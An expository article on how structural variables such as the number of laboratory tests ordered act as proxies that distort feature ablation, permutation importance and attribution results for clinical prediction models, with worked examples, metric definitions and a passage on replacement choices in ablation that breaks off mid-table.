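# How Event Counts and Other Structural Variables Distort Feature Ablation and Attribution Tests

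## Background: removing features to learn what a model uses

Feature ablation tests what a predictive model depends on. A researcher removes part of the model's input, measures how much worse its predictions become, and treats the drop as the importance of what was removed. Feature attribution, a related method, leaves the input intact and divides the credit for a prediction among its parts. Researchers apply both to medical records, text, images and software logs. Both can mislead when how people recorded the data predicts the outcome almost as well as the data themselves.

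*Accuracy and Calibration of Computational Approaches for Inpatient Mortality Predictive Modeling* (Nakas, Schütz and colleagues, 2016) analyzes 106,688 admissions to Bern's university hospital, of which 2,568 (2.41%) ended in death. It evaluates an existing risk score, ALaRMS, which assigns points for age, sex and the first results of up to 23 laboratory tests. A random patient who died had a higher score than a random survivor 85.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. The number of tests alone, without any of their results, ranked such pairs correctly 78.6% of the time, and adding age and sex raised this to 80.1%.

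The number of different tests a patient receives predicts death because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Patients who died had received 15.1 different tests on average, compared with 10.5 for the others. In the model with age and sex, each additional test multiplied the predicted odds of death by 1.26, so five more tests roughly tripled them.

Deleting the results therefore lowers performance, but about five-sixths of the score's advantage over chance remains. The comparison somewhat favors the count, because Nakas and colleagues fitted the count model to Bern's own patients but took the ALaRMS points from elsewhere. Their best model built on the results reached 91.2%, so the results contain information that a count does not.

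### Content, structure and what remains

A content feature is the information that an event or input element carries, such as a haemoglobin of 90 g/L, the words of a message or the colour of a pixel. A structural variable is a property of how the input is laid out or recorded, such as the number of events, their timing, the length of the sequence or which fields someone filled in. The distinction also applies outside medicine. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) examines how well language models count the items in a list, and separates the kind of item listed from list length, token count and formatting.

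Structural variables in a hospital record roughly capture what clinicians do rather than what they find. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, point out that a non-routine test order records a clinician's decision, while the result records the patient's physiology. Researchers can compute structural variables without looking at any results. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, use two such variables for intensive care. Measurement frequency is the number of observations of a variable in a block of time, and the missing-data rate is the number of hours in which an expected vital sign has no entry.

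A structural proxy is a structural variable that predicts the outcome and can therefore stand in for content that a researcher has removed. The number of tests in Bern is an example. Medical statisticians have related terms. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) uses "informative observation" to mean that sicker people tend to get measured more often, and *Preserving Informative Presence* takes its title from the idea that the mere existence of an entry is informative.

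Residual signal is the wider term, covering all the information about the outcome that remains in the input after the removal, including other content. If a researcher deletes urea and leaves creatinine, another marker of kidney function, much of the residual signal will reflect ordinary physiology. Residual signal becomes a problem when the researcher believes that all the content is gone and forgets that the structure remains.

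### What can survive a removal

Researchers can easily forget to remove part of an event, because data formats often store one event in several pieces. *TWICE* (2026), a generative model of intensive-care patients, represents a laboratory result with one token (the unit of input that the model processes) for the test and another for the decile of its value, and uses further tokens for the time between events. Removing the value tokens still leaves the model with the name of every test, their sequence and the time between them. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) gives the laboratory order its own token, placed at the time of the order, and represents the result with two later tokens, so deleting the result would leave the order in place.

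The table ranks what may be left, from least to most revealing, for an invented patient with four entries in one night.

| What survives | What the model still receives |
|---|---|
| Total count | Four entries |
| Timing | One entry at 02:10, three at 05:15 |
| Mask | The first three entries have a number attached, the fourth has none |
| Typed counts | Two troponin tests, one creatinine test, one blood culture |
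| Values | Troponin rose from 0.02 to 0.60 µg/L; creatinine was 88 µmol/L |

The ranking is approximate. Typed counts (the number of events of each kind) include the total count but not the times, so a test in the middle of the night is counted the same as one at noon.

The mask records which input positions are present and which are missing or removed, and its place in the ranking depends on its layout. The mask in the table covers a list of unnamed entries, but clinical models more often use a grid. In *Multi-view Integration Learning for Irregularly-sampled Clinical Time Series* (2021), the mask is a matrix with a row for each time and a column for each variable, marking what was observed. Adding up the troponin column gives the number of troponin measurements. This kind of mask contains every typed count and the timing, so it ranks just below the values themselves. The simpler "missing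 indicators" in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which flag when a variable is absent, also identify the variable.

A model built on typed counts still receives clinical content. *EHR2Trace* (2026) includes a mortality model whose inputs are counts of each medical code in a patient's history. Such a model can learn a good deal about the patient without any measured values. Where a code stands for a diagnosis, a count of one tells the model that the patient received that diagnosis. Test orders carry content less directly. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues note, a model may learn that a heart attack is more likely when a troponin test has been ordered. The clinician has already examined the patient, and the choice of test reflects part of what they found.

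A test that doctors did not order can also suggest a normal or an abnormal result. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* lists reasons why doctors skip a test and what its absence suggests. A missing test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, most likely means a normal value, because the patient had no fever. A missing test for herpes zoster antibodies most likely means an abnormal value, because the patient had visible shingles and the doctor saw no need to confirm it. These inferences require knowing which test is missing, and typed counts provide that information.

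Deleting the values while keeping the count of each type of test measures what the values add to the doctors' choice of tests. This is useful to know, but it is smaller than the contribution of content as a whole. The total count is much closer to pure structure, although its predictive power, too, comes from clinicians' judgement of how ill the patient is.

### Ablation and attribution

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of an input or a model to see how much performance depends on it. Researchers do this either with the model they already have or with a new one.

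A frozen-model test changes a trained model's input or components without retraining it. For example, a researcher can shuffle the sodium results among patients before giving the records to a trained mortality model. If the predictions get worse, the model was using sodium. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) measures importance this way, usually called permutation importance. Other frozen-model tests replace the feature with zero or an average, or delete it. The altered record may then look unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop in performance may come from the unusual input.

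In a retraining test, the researcher trains a new model on data without the feature and compares it with the original. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, using a model that represents each clinical event as the sum of three vectors, for its code, time and value. They trained versions without the times, without the values and without both, keeping the codes in every version. When the test removes a single feature, the rise in error is that feature's leave-out importance, also called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance.

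Retraining avoids the odd inputs, but it lets the new model find substitutes for the removed feature. If the codes are still in place, every version of the model can use typed counts. A frozen-model test measures what one particular model relies on, while a retraining test measures whether the remaining data are enough for some model to do well. The two tests can disagree completely, because a model may depend heavily on a feature that a retrained model can replace with no loss of performance.

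Attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. Suppose a model puts one patient's risk of death at 12%, against an average of 2%. An attribution method might assign six of the ten extra percentage points to low albumin, three to age and one to sodium. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveys many "post-hoc" methods, which analyze a trained model without changing it. One of them, integrated gradients, moves from a baseline input to the real one and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way.

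The baseline is usually all zeros or the average input, and comparing a record with it can miss the effect of the record's structure. If the baseline has the same fields filled in as the real record, the comparison changes the values but not the number of tests. The scores then divide up the effect of the values and don't measure what the number of tests contributed.

The scores also can't be checked against known correct answers. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI* that a ground truth for explanations would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, and that an explanation people find plausible need not be faithful to the model. For example, a chart that credits albumin will look sensible to a doctor whether or not the model relies on albumin.

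### Measuring the loss: AUROC and AUPRC

The Bern percentages are values of the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is normally written as a fraction (0.858 for ALaRMS). The curve plots the share of positive cases a predictor catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A random predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

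*Actionwave* (2026), a benchmark for clinical prediction, states that low prevalence alone does not reduce the AUROC if the scores within each group keep the same distribution.

The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by contrast depends on how common positive cases are. Recall is the share of positive cases that the predictor flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. At one threshold, ALaRMS flagged 81.1% of the deaths in Bern and correctly left 74.4% of the survivors unflagged. Its precision was only 7.26%, because survivors outnumbered deaths by forty to one, so the 25.6% of survivors it wrongly flagged far outnumbered the deaths it caught. With the same two rates in a ward where one patient in five dies, precision would be about 44%.

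The chance level of AUPRC also depends on the share of positives in the data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the AUPRC of a random classifier as P/(P + N), which is that share. It is 0.5 for a balanced dataset, 0.09 with ten negatives for every positive, and 0.024 in Bern. An AUPRC of 0.10 would therefore be far below chance in a balanced dataset but about four times chance in Bern. AUROC and AUPRC can also differ widely for the same predictor. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) simulates a rare outcome for which the AUROC is 0.95 and average precision, a common way to summarise the precision-recall curve, is 0.32.

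McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two in a form that shows where they part. Let *t* be the score of a randomly drawn positive case, and FPR(*t*) the share of negatives that score above it. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{FPR}(t)]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{negative}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

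The AUROC weights all false positives equally. The AUPRC divides each one's weight by the share of all cases that score above *t*, so a false positive near the top of the ranking lowers the AUPRC more than one further down.

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots for rare outcomes because they think people misjudge what a good-looking specificity means when negatives are plentiful. McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that rarity makes the AUPRC the better measure, and argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter in use. Their argument seems stronger for comparing models, though the warning about misreading specificity still holds. For ablation, the AUROC has the practical advantage of a fixed chance level, which makes it easy to see how much of a model's performance survived. The AUPRC's chance level depends on the prevalence, so the two should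 be reported together. If a researcher also drops the patients who had no tests, the prevalence will probably change, and the AUPRC can change even if the model ranks patients no better or worse.

### Two wrong conclusions

Suppose a researcher deletes the laboratory results, trains a new model on age, sex and the number of tests, and gets an AUROC of 0.80, nearly as high as the original model's. The original model may still have used every laboratory value it received. The new model does nearly as well because the number of tests serves as a proxy for those values, so the result does not show that the values don't matter. If the hospital dropped them from its risk model and later gave every new patient the same standard panel of tests, the number of tests would be the same for everyone and would no longer help predict risk.

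The second wrong conclusion is that a full model must understand the content of laboratory results because it performs well on them, when its accuracy came from structure. This objection partly applies to ALaRMS, a sum of points that Nakas and colleagues found rose steadily with the number of tests. When they divided the score by that number, the AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.819, not far above the 0.801 they got from the count, age and sex. The division is a crude correction. Very ill patients have both more tests and worse results, so it probably removes some real physiology along with the structure. Even so, the original 0.858 overstates how much the chemistry contributed.

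Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how a model that has learned from test orders could fail in clinical use. A doctor suspects a condition with a poor prognosis, orders a test for it, and rules the condition out when the result comes back normal. The model may still rate the patient as high risk, because the order is in the record and the normal result makes little difference to the prediction.

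## Theory: what importance measures report when content and structure overlap

In Bern, the number of tests and their results each predict death, and much of the information about a patient's risk in the results can be inferred from the number alone. When two inputs overlap like this, importance measures give different values, even with unlimited data, because they are defined differently. A small invented example lets us calculate each value exactly.

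Let Y be an outcome that is 1 for half of all patients and 0 for the other half. C is a content feature, such as whether a laboratory result is abnormal, and it matches Y for 90% of patients. S is a structural variable, such as whether the patient had many tests, and it matches Y for 85%. Among patients with the same outcome, C and S are independent. Patients fall into four groups, depending on whether C matches Y and whether S matches Y, and multiplying the rates gives the share of patients in each group.

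| Kind of patient | Share of all patients |
|---|---|
| C and S both match Y | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 |
| Only C matches Y | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
| Only S matches Y | 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 |
| Neither matches Y | 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 |

C and S agree for 78% of patients, and the best prediction is then their shared value. For the other 22% they disagree, and C is right more often than S (13.5% of all patients against 8.5%). The most accurate model therefore always predicts the value of C, and its accuracy is 0.90.

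### Five definitions of importance

Three of the five measures compare the best possible predictors that use different sets of features. The notation here follows Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. Let R\*(A) be the lowest expected error of any predictor that sees only the features in the set A, and R\*(∅) the error of the best constant guess. The predictive value of A is

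$$v(A) = R^*(\varnothing) - R^*(A)$$

If error means the share of wrong predictions, a constant guess is wrong half the time in the example, so v(C) = 0.40, v(S) = 0.35 and v(C,S) = 0.40.

**Marginal importance** is the predictive value of a feature on its own, v(C) or v(S). v(S) is how much a structure-only baseline outperforms chance.

**Leave-out importance** is the value that disappears when a researcher drops the feature and trains again:

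$$\text{LOCO}(C) = v(C,S) - v(S) = 0.40 - 0.35 = 0.05$$

The retrained model has only S, so it predicts S and scores 0.85. Dropping S instead does not lower the score, because the best model does not depend on it.

**Permutation importance** concerns one trained model *f*, which stays frozen. With ℓ as the loss on a single prediction,

$$\text{PI}(C) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, f(C^{\pi}, S))] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, f(C, S))]$$

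where C^π is the value of C from a randomly chosen patient. The frozen model predicts C^π, which is unrelated to the current patient's outcome, so it is right half the time. Accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.50, a drop of 0.40. Shuffling S changes no prediction and costs nothing.

**Conditional permutation importance** has the same formula, but the replacement value comes from a random patient who has the same S. C equals S for 78% of patients, so the redrawn value also equals S 78% of the time. It matches Y if S is right and the redraw agrees with S, or if S is wrong and the redraw disagrees with it:

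$$0.85 \times 0.78 + 0.15 \times 0.22 = 0.663 + 0.033 = 0.696$$

The frozen model's accuracy drops by 0.204. The retrained model has also lost everything about C that S does not reveal, but it scores 0.85. The frozen model does worse because it still predicts from the C column, which now holds a noisy copy of S, and doesn't use the clean S beside it. Only 0.05 of the drop comes from information that no model could recover, and the other 0.154 arises because the frozen model can't switch to S.

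**Shapley importance** averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features could enter the model. For feature *j* among *p* features,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \subseteq [p] \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(p-|A|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{j\}) - v(A)\bigr]$$

Two features can enter in only two orders. C adds 0.40 if it enters first and 0.05 if it enters after S, for an average of 0.225. S adds 0.35 if it enters first and nothing if it enters after C, for an average of 0.175. The two averages sum to 0.40, the whole advantage over chance. This version divides up a model's performance, whereas common attribution scores divide up single predictions.

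| Measure | C | S | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.40 | 0.35 | How well does the feature predict by itself? |
| Leave-out | 0.05 | 0 | How much does it add to the other features? |
| Permutation | 0.40 | 0 | How much does this model rely on it? |
| Conditional permutation | 0.204 | 0 | How much does this model rely on the part that the other features don't reveal? |
| Shapley | 0.225 | 0.175 | What is its share of the total, averaged over orders of entry? |

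A paper could therefore report "the importance of laboratory values" as anything from 0.05 to 0.40 for the same data and model.

### The same example in bits

Accuracy depends only on the model's decisions, so it misses some of what S contributes. C is right 98% of the time when S agrees with it (0.765/0.78), but only 61% of the time when S disagrees (0.135/0.22). S therefore changes how confident a model should be, even though it never changes the decision. Leaving out S has no effect on accuracy, but it lowers AUROC by 0.063, from 0.963 for the best combination of C and S to 0.90 for C alone.

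Mutual information, measured in bits, counts every such change in probability. A balanced yes-or-no outcome has one bit of uncertainty. Write h(p) for the uncertainty that remains when the chance of being wrong is p, so h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). Then

$$I(Y;C) = 1 - h(0.10) = 0.531$$

$$I(Y;S) = 1 - h(0.15) = 0.390$$

$$I(Y;C,S) = 1 - [0.78\,h(0.019) + 0.22\,h(0.386)] = 0.681$$

Together C and S carry 0.681 bits, well short of the 0.921 that adding their separate amounts would give. The chain rule of information theory splits the joint amount without counting anything twice:

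$$I(Y;C,S) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;C \mid S)$$

$$0.681 = 0.390 + 0.291$$

The last term, I(Y;C|S), is the information that C adds once S is known, and leave-out importance measures only this term. This follows when error is measured by log loss, which penalises a model by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The lowest log loss achievable with a set of features is H(Y | features), the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing them. The leave-out importance of C is therefore H(Y|S) − H(Y|C,S), which is the definition of I(Y;C|S). Here S stands for everything left after C is removed, including any information in the mask.

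C alone carries 0.531 bits, but retraining without it loses only 0.291 bits. C and S share the other 0.240 bits, which the chain rule assigns to whichever feature comes first. Removing the structure S instead would give a split of 0.531 bits for C and 0.150 for S.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that, under squared error, leave-out importance equals half the conditional permutation importance. This shared quantity is the average variance in the best prediction that remains once all the other features are fixed. The factor of one half is needed because permutation compares two random draws, and the mean squared difference between two draws is twice their variance.

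The example confirms this for a model that outputs probabilities. Retraining without C raises the mean squared error by 0.061, from 0.067 to 0.128, and redrawing C given S in the frozen model raises it by 0.121, about twice as much. Accuracy fell by 0.05 in the first test and 0.204 in the second, about four times as much. Researchers who substitute one test for the other because the two are equivalent in theory should check that the loss is squared error.

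### Available information and used information

*Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes extrinsic importance, which is how a given algorithm uses features in its predictions, from intrinsic importance, which is how well the features could predict in the population, whatever the algorithm. In the example, S contains 0.390 bits of information about the outcome, and a model that always predicts C uses none of them. Retraining without C and scoring 0.85 shows that S is informative but gives no evidence that the original model used it.

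A model's accuracy doesn't show which variable it relies on, either. Suppose one model always predicts C and another always predicts S. Their accuracies are 0.90 and 0.85, a gap that could easily go unnoticed in a small test set. Shuffling C lowers the first model's accuracy by 0.40 and doesn't change the second's.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's "model class reliance" as a way to report this ambiguity. It is the range of a feature's permutation importance across all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. For models within 0.05 of the best accuracy, the range for C in the example is 0 to 0.40. The data and a model's accuracy therefore barely constrain how much it relies on content, so a researcher who wants to know about a particular model has to test that model.

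Available information is the right thing to measure when deciding what data to collect. Wolock and colleagues apply their measure to an HIV vaccine trial in South Africa, where organisers want to recruit people at high risk of infection and each additional question or assay takes money and effort. Which features an existing model uses doesn't matter to organisers deciding what to collect. The measure also lets the analyst choose the comparison set, and so compare structure plus content with structure alone. Conditional probing makes the same comparison for a model's internal representations.

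When a feature adds nothing, so that its true leave-out importance is zero, the variance of the estimate also shrinks to zero and the usual t-test is no longer valid. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) reviews the fixes. An analyst can refit on separate data, which makes real effects harder to detect, or artificially inflate the variance.

Their own method redraws the feature twice, once from a prediction based on the other features and once from a prediction that also uses the outcome. If the feature adds nothing to the other features, knowing the outcome does not help predict the feature, and the model's losses on the two redraws have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the feature matters. The method works with an already trained model and needs no held-out test set, but its exact guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the two prediction functions,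 which in practice the analyst has to estimate.

### Impossible records

Shuffling can also create records unlike any in the training data. The worked example avoids this problem. Shuffling C raises the share of patients for whom C and S disagree from 22% to 50%, but every combination of the two still occurs in the training data. Suppose instead that a record has one field for the number of troponin tests and another for the highest troponin value. Shuffling the values gives some patients a troponin of 0.60 µg/L although nobody ever tested them, and leaves others with three tests and no value. The training data contains no such records, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary.

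Hooker and Mentch (2019) call this extrapolation in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*. Siyu Zhou joined them for the later version, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. In their example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy as features, so shuffling pregnancy means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues give the further examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

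Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features with known linear effects on an outcome. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all ten were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked that pair above the other three features with the same coefficient for forests and networks, and often above the one with 1.2. The ranking for the linear model stayed correct. The error required both correlated features and a flexible model, and most clinical prediction projects have both.

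Their simpler simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is closely correlated with x₁. The real data lie along a diagonal, where both features are high or both are low, and a random forest learns the right pattern there. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree bases its prediction on distant records, and in some trees x₂ determines which records those are. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into those corners and changes their predictions, so x₂ appears important even though it is irrelevant. With neural networks, the measured error rises for a different reason, which is that predictions in the corners vary widely from one trained network to the next.

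The choice of method changes feature rankings on real data too. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 14 features to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high in the standard permutation measure, but quite low when they shuffled each feature and retrained the model before measuring the loss. A researcher selecting features by the standard measure might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

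An irrelevant feature can appear important even without extrapolation. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, work this out for a linear model. Training on a finite sample almost always gives an irrelevant feature *j* some small weight ŵⱼ, and the weights of the correlated features shift to compensate. As the test set grows, the permutation importance of the irrelevant feature approaches

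$$2\hat{w}_j\, u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_{-j})\,(w_{-j} - \hat{w}_{-j})$$

Here *u* describes how feature *j* depends on the other features, and the last bracket contains the errors in those other features' weights. Training determines all of these quantities, so a larger test set doesn't bring the score to zero.

Suppose that the outcome is X₁ plus noise, and that X₂ has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. Both have variance 1. Training gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of the correct 1 and 0. Because X₂ is nearly a copy of X₁, the two mistakes almost cancel, and they add only 0.002 to the squared error. Shuffling X₂ stops them from cancelling, and the added error rises to 0.020. X₂ therefore gets an importance of 0.018, which will be statistically significant if the test set is large enough. This score is too small to upset a ranking, which fits with Hooker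 and Mentch's finding that linear models rank features correctly, but it matters when the researcher asks whether a feature has any importance at all.

Conditional permutation fixes this case. Chamma and colleagues predict the feature from the others with a random forest, shuffle only the prediction errors among patients, and add them back to the predictions. They prove that the score of an irrelevant feature goes to zero as the training and test sets grow. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is exactly zero because the redrawn X₂ has the same relationship to X₁ as the original.

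The fix can still produce impossible records. Borgonovo and colleagues show that adding shuffled errors pushes some points beyond the range of the data. This would be common with structural variables. If the forest predicts 0.4 tests for a patient and the shuffled error is −1.2, the new record has −0.8 tests. To keep every new value within the observed range, Borgonovo and colleagues propose converting each feature to its rank on a normal curve, shuffling the errors on that scale, and converting back. They prove that this reproduces the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they depend on each other as jointly normal variables do. Hospital records probably violate this assumption where content and structure overlap, since a test value exists only if someone ordered the test.

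### The dispute over shared credit

Conditional measures avoid most impossible records, but they give low scores to features that overlap with others. Hooker and Mentch show that in a linear model, the permutation importance of a feature with coefficient β is proportional to β² times the feature's variance, while its conditional importance is proportional to β² times the variance that the other features can't predict. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of each feature's variance is unpredictable from the other, so its conditional importance is about a fifth of its permutation importance, although the coefficient is the same. Researchers disagree about whether this reduction is an error.

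In *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024) tested a conditional importance measure based on knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that keep the correlations among them. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting and used a correctly specified linear model. The measure ranked two correlated features correctly at correlations up to 0.5 but too low above that. Permutation importance in random forests ranked them too high.

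They also prove why the change comes at 0.5. If the correlation between the features, ρ, is at most 0.5, a knockoff can be uncorrelated with its original, but above 0.5 the correlation between knockoff and original is at least 2ρ − 1. At ρ = 0.9 that correlation is at least 0.8, so replacing the feature with its knockoff changes little. This is a real limit of knockoffs, but "too low" here means lower than the coefficient implies, and a conditional measure is supposed to fall as features overlap more.

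The low score is correct when the question is how much a variable adds to the others. Chamma and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an additional measurement is worth acquiring for a diagnosis. If a hospital already stores every test order and wants to know how much the results would add to its risk model, the leave-out figures of 0.05 in accuracy and 0.29 bits are the right measure. The 0.40 and 0.53 would overstate the benefit because they include information the hospital already has.

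Du and colleagues, by contrast, argue that conditional measures "dramatically underestimate" the importance of features that depend on other predictors. In one of their extreme examples, the outcome is β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ plus noise, and X₁ and X₂ are exact copies of each other. Leave-out and conditional permutation importance are then zero for both features, however large the coefficients.

In the next, more troubling example, X₁ is the square of X₂, and the outcome depends only on X₁. X₁ has zero importance because X₂ determines it, and X₂ has zero importance because it adds no information beyond X₁, even though together they account for everything predictable about the outcome.

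Structural variables are often related in this way. The total count is the sum of the typed counts, so its leave-out importance is exactly zero in any dataset that includes all the typed counts, even if a model relies on it heavily. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that the theory of variable selection usually assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, and that this assumption guarantees a unique set of important features. The assumption fails when a dataset includes the total and all the typed counts, so the set is no longer guaranteed to be unique.

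The alternative that Du and colleagues propose has three steps. It first maps the features to new variables that are independent of each other, using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. It then measures the importance of each new variable, where overlap is no longer a problem. Finally it passes this importance back to the original features, according to how strongly each of them changes with each new variable:

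$$\phi_{X_l} = \sum_{j} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{V}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j}) \left(\frac{\partial S_l(Z)}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Z stands for the new variables, η(Z) is the best prediction from them, and S_l(Z) is the expected value of feature *l* given Z (S_l is unrelated to the structural variable S). Each of the two exact copies receives the whole predictable variance, compared with half under Shapley importance and none under leave-out importance.

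Du and colleagues later soften their criticism. They accept that leave-out and conditional permutation importance suit feature selection, and they say a high score on their own measure does not make a feature indispensable. They also acknowledge that the score depends on the analyst's choices, such as the transport cost and the distribution of the new variables.

They are right that a leave-out score near zero doesn't show that a model ignores a feature. But their measure describes the true relationship between features and outcome, not what a trained model uses. It is designed to credit any feature that carries predictive signal, even one that adds nothing to the others, so a structural proxy would get a substantial score even if the model never used it. A frozen-model test with plausible replacement values is still more direct evidence of whether a particular model relies on laboratory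 values.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen regard the measures as suited to different questions, and recommend choosing one based on the decision to be made. They illustrate this with an outcome equal to the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise. A third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z with correlation ρ. All three have zero marginal importance, because a product of independent, centred features can't be predicted from one of them alone. Their conditional importances are 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q.

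Q nevertheless receives some Shapley credit, because it helps predict the product when W is known and Z is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen don't consider this an error. Their example also implies that a structure-only baseline will score no better than chance if structure matters only in combination with content, even though the full model needs the structure.

### A simulation with known answers

Permutation tests need only the trained model, but marginal, leave-out and Shapley importance are defined by the best possible predictors, which are unknown except in textbook examples. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how closely real models recover the true values of these three measures. They compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and an elastic net, a form of linear regression. A tabular foundation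 model is pretrained and makes predictions for a new table by using that table's labelled rows as context, without further training.

They generated normally distributed features with four roles. Signals affected the outcome. Each redundant feature was paired with a signal, and the pair affected the outcome only through its average. Proxies were correlated with a signal but had no effect of their own, and null features were unrelated to everything else. A table with 10 features had two signals, one redundant feature, one proxy and six nulls, and a table with 50 had five times as many of each. The 48 scenarios combined these two table widths with 200 or 1,000 training rows, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and four shapes of relationship. They ran each scenario 50 times and estimated importance on 2,000 fresh rows, or on 128 of them for the Shapley scores.

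The foundation models did best on marginal importance. For nonlinear relationships, TabPFN-3 correctly identified 94% of the features with non-zero importance and TabICLv2 91%, compared with 77% to 85% for the boosted trees. (The researchers told each method how many features to select.)

When the outcome consisted only of products of features, the true marginal importance of every feature was zero. The absolute values of the boosted trees' scores nevertheless summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.07 times for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 times for TabICLv2. Part of this gap may come from the test procedure, because the trees kept the settings chosen for the full table even when they were trained on a single feature, which encourages overfitting.

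The foundation models had a smaller lead over the trees on leave-out importance, the measure that matters most for content and structure. In the nonlinear scenarios, the rank correlation between estimated and true importance was 0.81 to 0.82 for the foundation models and 0.74 to 0.78 for the trees. Where only products mattered, it was 0.73 to 0.75 for the foundation models and 0.65 to 0.71 for the trees. The foundation models lost their advantage in one difficult setting, with 50 features, 1,000 rows, a correlation of 0.9 and products only. TabPFN-3 identified about 67% of the important features in that setting and TabICLv2 57%, while the trees averaged 75%. Neither family was clearly better on Shapley importance, which was practical to compute only for 10 features. Both had rank correlations of about 0.8 in the nonlinear scenarios.

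A retraining test can thus misjudge added value even when the researcher has chosen the right measure, and strongly correlated features that act in combination are difficult even for good models. Real records are probably harder still. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used continuous features with a known joint distribution and left categorical and missing inputs to future work, whereas structural variables in hospital records and logs are mostly counts, categories and patterns of missing entries.

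## Experiments on trained models: what zeroing, masking and deleting leave behind

In a frozen-model test, the researcher must choose what replaces the removed content, and the replacement can also change the predictions. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two causes of the drop in performance: deletion, in which the model loses information it needed, and spoofing, in which the replacement gives it false information. If a researcher sets every potassium result to zero, the model loses the patient's real potassium level and also receives a value that no living patient could have.

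Li and Janson estimate the size of the second effect, spoofing, by searching for the constant replacement value that harms the model least. A constant carries no information about the individual input, so any extra harm from another uninformative replacement is spoofing. They tested this on components inside GPT-2-small as it completed sentences about who gave an object to whom. For the median component, the loss from the best constant was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from using the component's average, and 17.7% of the loss from using its value on a random other input. Most of the median component's importance, as measured by zeroing, was therefore an artefact.

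Spoofing makes the removed content look more important than it was, while structure that survives the removal makes it look less important. Choosing a better replacement constant doesn't correct the second error, because a record with the same harmless number in every value field still has as many fields as the original.

### Removing three results from a ten-event record

Suppose a record has ten events, one every hour from 01:00 to 10:00. Events 4, 5 and 9 are laboratory results, and the rest are vital signs. A researcher wants to know how much a mortality model depends on the laboratory results, and can remove them in several ways.

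| Method | Length | Positions | Timestamps | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or average value | 10 events | Unchanged | All ten | Usually still marks all ten as present |
| Placeholder token | 10 events | Unchanged | All ten | The placeholders show which three are missing |
| Blurred or infilled value | 10 events | Unchanged | All ten | Marks all ten as present |
| Hiding the events from the model's attention | 7 visible events | Original numbers, with gaps at 4, 5 and 9 | Seven | The attention mask lists the gaps |
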